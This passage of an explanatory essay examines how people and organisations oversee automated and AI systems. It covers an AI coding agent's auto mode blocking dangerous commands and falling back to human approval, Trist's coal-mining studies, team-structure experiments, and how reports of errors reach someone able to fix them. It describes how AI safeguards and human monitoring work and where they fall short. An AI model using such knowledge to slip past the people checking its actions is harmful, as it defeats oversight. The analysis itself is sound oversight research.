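In the test with paid testers, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the model had allowed, so blocking every command that either rejected would have raised the total to only 943. This is strong evidence for using the model rather than relying on people who approve commands out of habit. It is weaker evidence about how the model compares with attentive experts, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review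 high-stakes changes to live systems.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the developer to approve each action. The developer may then have to judge a command in the middle of work they have not followed for an hour, like Bainbridge's operator taking over a plant. A record of the agent's actions would help them catch up, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

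## Factory teams that must deal with failures of automation

A developer who supervises a coding agent mostly works alone, so catching an error depends on one person's attention and skill. In a factory, several people run connected machines, and the person who notices a fault may not have caused it or be able to fix it. Whether the team corrects the fault also depends on who talks to whom and who has permission to act. Researchers studied this problem in coal mines decades before factories had AI.

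### How mechanisation divided the miners

In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute published a study of longwall mining, in which miners used machines to work a long coal face in stages over three shifts. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had handled the entire cycle and managed themselves. Trist (1981) recounts in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the longwall method gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors.

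Bamforth, a former miner, had found an exception at his old colliery in Yorkshire. The men on a new seam had gone back to self-managing groups while keeping the machinery, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, saying it would raise expectations that could not be met.

The Tavistock researchers later found similar groups elsewhere and could compare the two arrangements. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes two coal faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On one, management had split the men into 14 groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, the men had formed a single team that rotated jobs and shared its pay equally.

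| | 14 separate groups | One self-managing team |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Working time spent outside the normal cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the coal was loaded | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20% | 8.2% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut of coal | 12 | at least 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

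The second row matters most for error catching. Of its 32 percentage points, 7 were unavoidable and 25 were extra work that one group had made for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they left some for the loaders to dig out. The loaders were paid by the ton and took little care over how their roof supports would affect the men who moved the conveyor. Those men left old supports lying where the next cut would be made. Nobody objected to inheriting these problems, because the company paid extra for clearing them up.

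On the self-managing face, a man who left a mess might have to deal with it himself on a later shift, and the mess would reduce his pay whether or not he did. The team kept the face straight and clear, and when it fell behind, it decided for itself which jobs to finish first.

The comparison covers only one face of each kind. The two teams also differed in pay, and 42% of the self-managing team's possible earnings depended on output, so shared pay alone might explain much of the difference. The output figures in the table also do not adjust for the divided face's less efficient haulage system. Trist later reported a smaller advantage, 25% more output, over a face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel.

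Mechanisation may also have mattered less than the 1951 study suggested. Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that miners' groups kept their autonomy through new machinery and changes in pay, and lost it only when full automation arrived together with surveillance systems that let managers see how the men worked.

### Designing the work along with the machine

Sociotechnical design grew out of these studies. Its first principle, joint optimisation, is to design the technology and the organisation of work together, because each affects how well the other performs. Engineers had usually chosen the machinery first and then created whatever jobs it seemed to require. The two coal faces used the same equipment but organised the work differently, which showed that the machinery did not dictate the jobs.

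The second principle is to control problems close to where they arise. Sociotechnical designers call a departure from the plan a variance, and treat it as a key variance if it significantly affects both production and its costs. In the method Trist describes, designers list the steps of the work, identify the key variances, and record who controls each one and which ones pass from one department to another. The theory predicts that a group will get better results, and its workers will be more satisfied, the more key variances it can control itself.

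The consultancy's $45,000 invoice is an office example of this. Suppose the procurement department sets the policy, an accounts clerk can see the flag in the supplier's record, and an IT team maintains the AI agent's written procedures. An error that begins in procurement then becomes visible in accounts, but only IT can correct it. The company could shorten this path by letting the accounts team change the threshold or by adding someone from IT to that team.

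Local control is risky with software because one mistake can affect much more work. A clerk who enters the wrong threshold affects every later invoice, not just a single area, as when a miner sets a roof support badly. A company might therefore let the team pause the agent immediately but require procurement to confirm any change to the agent's rules.

The early researchers also distinguished two ways to build in spare capacity. An organisation can add people who do the same narrow job, or it can teach each person several jobs. Teaching several jobs helps more with errors that look normal from a single position. A colleague who has worked in procurement may notice something that a second accounts clerk would miss, because the second clerk sees the same information as the first, like two members of a flight crew watching the same screen.

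### Teams with a leader and teams without one

The miners chose their own form of organisation, so the men on the self-managing face may already have differed from the others. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing how each team is organised. Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues did this in *How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures* (2025), using a laboratory that simulated a realistic industrial setting. Teams ran automated machinery with help from an AI-based assistant and had to deal with failures of the automation. Some teams had a hierarchy with a leader, and others shared responsibility and managed themselves.

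The self-managed teams communicated more often and better, produced more, and made fewer errors. These were production errors, so the result does not measure what share of failures the teams caught. A team could make fewer errors because it noticed failures sooner, repaired them better, or worked more carefully when nothing had failed.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues report that communication "fully mediated" the effect of team organisation on performance. Mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step, here communication, and a part that doesn't.

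In an invented example, self-managed teams make 2.2 fewer errors than teams with a leader and exchange ten more messages. Among teams organised in the same way, each extra message is associated with 0.2 fewer errors. Communication then accounts for 10 × 0.2 = 2 errors of the difference, which leaves a direct effect of 0.2. If the direct effect is too small to distinguish from chance, researchers call the mediation full.

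The weak point is the estimate that each message prevents 0.2 errors. An experimenter can assign teams to a form of organisation, but the teams decide how much they talk. Capable or friendly teams may both talk more and make fewer errors. If this accounts for half the link between messages and errors, each message prevents only 0.1 errors. Communication then explains one of the 2.2 errors, and something else about self-management, such as a stronger sense of responsibility, explains the other 1.2. The total effect is still 2.2, because random assignment makes the two kinds of team comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the effect is divided correctly. If the experiment has few teams, the part that communication doesn't explain can also be fairly large and still look like chance.

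Krzywdzinski and colleagues suggest that factories either adopt self-management or improve communication within hierarchies. The first suggestion is based on the comparison between teams. The second is easier for most companies to adopt, since they could keep their supervisors, but it depends on communication being the real cause of the difference between the teams. An experiment could test this by comparing self-managed teams with teams that have a leader and a fixed routine for sharing what each person has noticed.

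### When a better player makes the team worse

Replacing a person with a machine can disrupt a team even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment on recruiters, studied this with Kogut and Perkowski in *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025). Players of a video game collected ingredients for recipes in one-minute rounds. Two pairs shared the screen, so each player had to coordinate with a partner and avoid bumping into the other pair.

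Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Bruce Kogut, describes a study of 110 two-person teams. Playing alone, people collected an average of 6.4 ingredients per round and the game's built-in AI player collected 7.5, or 17% more. Only 3% of the people outperformed it. The teams then played 12 rounds, and in some teams the AI replaced one member after the sixth round.

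In the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap was about half that size in the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round.

Judging by solo scores, replacing one person with the AI should have raised a team's score by about 9%, since two average people would collect 6.4 + 6.4 = 12.8 ingredients and a person with the AI would collect 6.4 + 7.5 = 13.9. Even in the last round, the teams with the AI only recovered to the level of the human pairs. The 9% is a rough benchmark, because solo scores do not simply add up when players can get in each other's way.

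Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* attributes the decline partly to coordination. With an AI player in the game, people found it harder to anticipate one another's movements and collided more. They also put in less effort and trusted their team less. Although the whole team received a bonus for good results, 84% preferred a human partner.

The damage was greatest in teams with low or medium skill. Highly skilled teams collected slightly more after an AI joined them. *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) listed skill as something the researchers would test, so this difference is less likely to be a chance finding. The plan also predicted that an AI would lower performance by interfering with a team's routines.

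Any new partner, human or AI, disrupts a routine. The 8% figure compares teams that received an AI with teams that did not change, so it includes any disruption a human newcomer would also have caused. Kogut responds that the AI also harmed the pair playing alongside, whose members had not changed, and that only the AI had this spillover effect. In the first round after the replacement, the neighbouring pairs contributed as much to the overall decline as the pairs with the AI did.

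The AI player had no errors for people to catch, so the experiment didn't directly test oversight. It does suggest a problem that a company would miss if it tested an AI by itself. People often notice trouble because a colleague does something unexpected, and they may lose this cue when they don't know what to expect from the machine. Lower effort and trust could also make them less likely to check or tell others what they find.

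The measured decline lasted only about five minutes of play. A factory might accept a brief decline when it installs a machine once, but software updates could change how an AI behaves and force people to adjust again. The decline may also depend on the AI replacing a person. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* describes an experiment in which 776 product developers at Procter & Gamble did better with generative AI as an aid. That experiment measured the quality of their work, not whether they caught the AI's errors.

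### Getting a discovery to someone who can fix it

If an AI makes the same kind of error 20 times a month and the reviewer catches 30% of them, 14 errors get through every month until a catch leads to a permanent fix.

If the reviewer catches each error with probability c, and a share r of those catches leads to a fix, the reviewer will miss an average of (1 − c)/(c × r) errors before the fix.

| Catch rate | Catches that lead to a fix | Errors that get out before the fix |
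|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 11.7 |
| 30% | 100% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.7 |

A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors but always gets them fixed lets fewer through than one who catches 60% and gets one in five fixed. Good reporting can therefore prevent more errors than doubling the catch rate. The formula assumes that the AI keeps repeating one error, that each repetition is equally easy to notice and that the fix is immediate. It does not apply to one-off mistakes, and it underestimates how many errors get through when a reviewer has no way of seeing them, such as the use of an outdated rule that the screen doesn't show.

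*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines how organisations can make such fixes happen. Herrmann argues that companies must keep "the organization in the loop", not just a human. The argument draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which an AI uses machine data to estimate when equipment will need repair.

The approach links four activities, or loops: doing the original task, such as maintaining the machines, using the AI, adjusting the AI, and responding to changes in the surroundings. For example, an AI might predict a worn bearing, but a technician opens the machine and finds the bearing in good condition. The technician can close the machine and carry on, which completes the first two loops. But the AI will keep raising the same alarm unless someone also asks why it was wrong.

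The technician may not be able to answer that alone. A maintenance specialist might know that the factory has started using a harder material that makes the machine vibrate more. A data specialist might know that the AI treats stronger vibration as a sign of wear. Together they can work out that the new material set off the alarm, and adjust the rule. According to Herrmann, adopting AI often requires specialists to interpret its output together, adapt the workflow and refine the rules.

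The technician's discovery can get that far only if the technician has time to record what the bearing looked like and a named person to send the record to. That person needs the authority to change the system, or direct access to someone who has it. The technician should also hear what happened, because people who never get an answer have little reason to send another report. The consultancy lacked the fourth loop because nobody was responsible for finding out which AI procedures relied on the old policy.

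Management cannot create all of this by issuing a rule. Herrmann distinguishes official regulations from the conventions people actually follow, which develop through everyday conversation. A company may require staff to log every AI error, but if the form takes ten minutes and the production target stays the same, the convention will be to fix the item without logging the error.

Workers also share much of what they know about mistakes in informal talk. *Inducing Error Management Culture*, a paper on experiments with teams, cites research suggesting that casual conversations help colleagues handle exceptions and correct mistakes and bad predictions. It also cites evidence that virtual teams exchange information less effectively than traditional ones. Reviewers who work from home on separate queues of AI output may therefore catch the same error many times without noticing the pattern. A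 shared record of corrections would help reveal such patterns if someone read it.

These practices take time from several people, and Herrmann acknowledges that managers need persuading that the effort is worthwhile. The chapter presents ten ways of organising work around an AI as possible variations, not as best practice. It does not compare how many errors went uncaught under each, so the case for them rests on the argument about repeated errors and on what happened at the two companies.

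### Do self-managed teams oversee AI better?

The laboratory experiment with AI assistance and the mining studies both favour self-management, and they suggest similar reasons. People in self-managed teams share more information and have to deal with problems they would otherwise pass on. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, because a controlled experiment and decades-old field studies have different weaknesses.

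*Structure and Learning in Self-Managed Teams* studied self-managed production teams at a large American high-technology company. Some teams had more specialised roles, more formal procedures and more hierarchy than others. On stable tasks, the more structured teams shared more information, had less frequent conflict and learned more, and their members felt safer speaking up. In some of the teams, the researchers also linked structure to gains in productivity. These are correlations, so successful teams may simply have found it easier to agree on roles and procedures.

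The Smith School of Business's *The Trouble with Self-Managing Teams* reports that the best leadership arrangement depends on the team's members. When members had different goals for their work, self-management hindered the flow of information, and a single leader made coordination easier.

All of these studies associate good teamwork with people sharing what they know, but their findings differ on which team structure encourages it. The kind of work may partly explain the difference. Checking the AI's normal output is a stable task, for which clear roles and a set procedure seem useful. When a failure is new to everyone, people need to pool what they have noticed, and a leader who controls the conversation can get in the way. A team could assign fixed responsibilities for routine checks and also let anyone stop the machine and call the others together.

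Shared responsibility also has a danger that did not arise in the mining studies, where the miners earned a common wage that fell if the work went badly. Reviewers on fixed salaries who share responsibility for an AI may each assume that somebody else has checked its output, much as some managers seemed to check less when told that an "AI employee" had done the work. A self-managed team may need to name one person for each check, even if the members take turns.

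Laboratory teams lack much of what determines whether oversight works in a company. Participants risk little by contradicting a leader because their careers are not at stake. In a real factory, a junior worker may keep quiet in front of a supervisor, so the disadvantage of hierarchy could be larger than the experiment suggests. On the other hand, a real supervisor often has years of experience and contacts in the department that maintains the AI, which a leader appointed for an experiment lacks.

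Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. A team of three has three pairs of people who need to keep each other informed, a team of ten has 45 and a team of 41 has 820. Open discussion may work in a small group but fail in a department. The large mining team avoided this problem, but its members worked in smaller groups and learned about the other jobs by rotating through them. Office staff who each know one specialised system cannot rotate as easily.

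An experiment also ends before the surrounding organisation can undermine the team. Trist describes a large organisation that set up 90 work teams over ten years, only two of which still existed when researchers looked. The main causes included layoffs during a recession, which broke up some teams, and lack of support from the wider organisation. Teams tended to fade after the person who started them left, even if they had done well economically. At a mine in the United States, self-managing sections did well on both productivity and safety, but the arrangement didn't spread, partly because experienced miners resented newcomers who got the top rate of pay by joining one.

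To learn which arrangement suits its AI, a company could plant the same errors in the work of several teams of each kind and follow the teams for at least a year. It should count the errors each team catches and how many of those catches lead to a change in the AI, since a team can be good at catching errors but poor at getting the AI changed.
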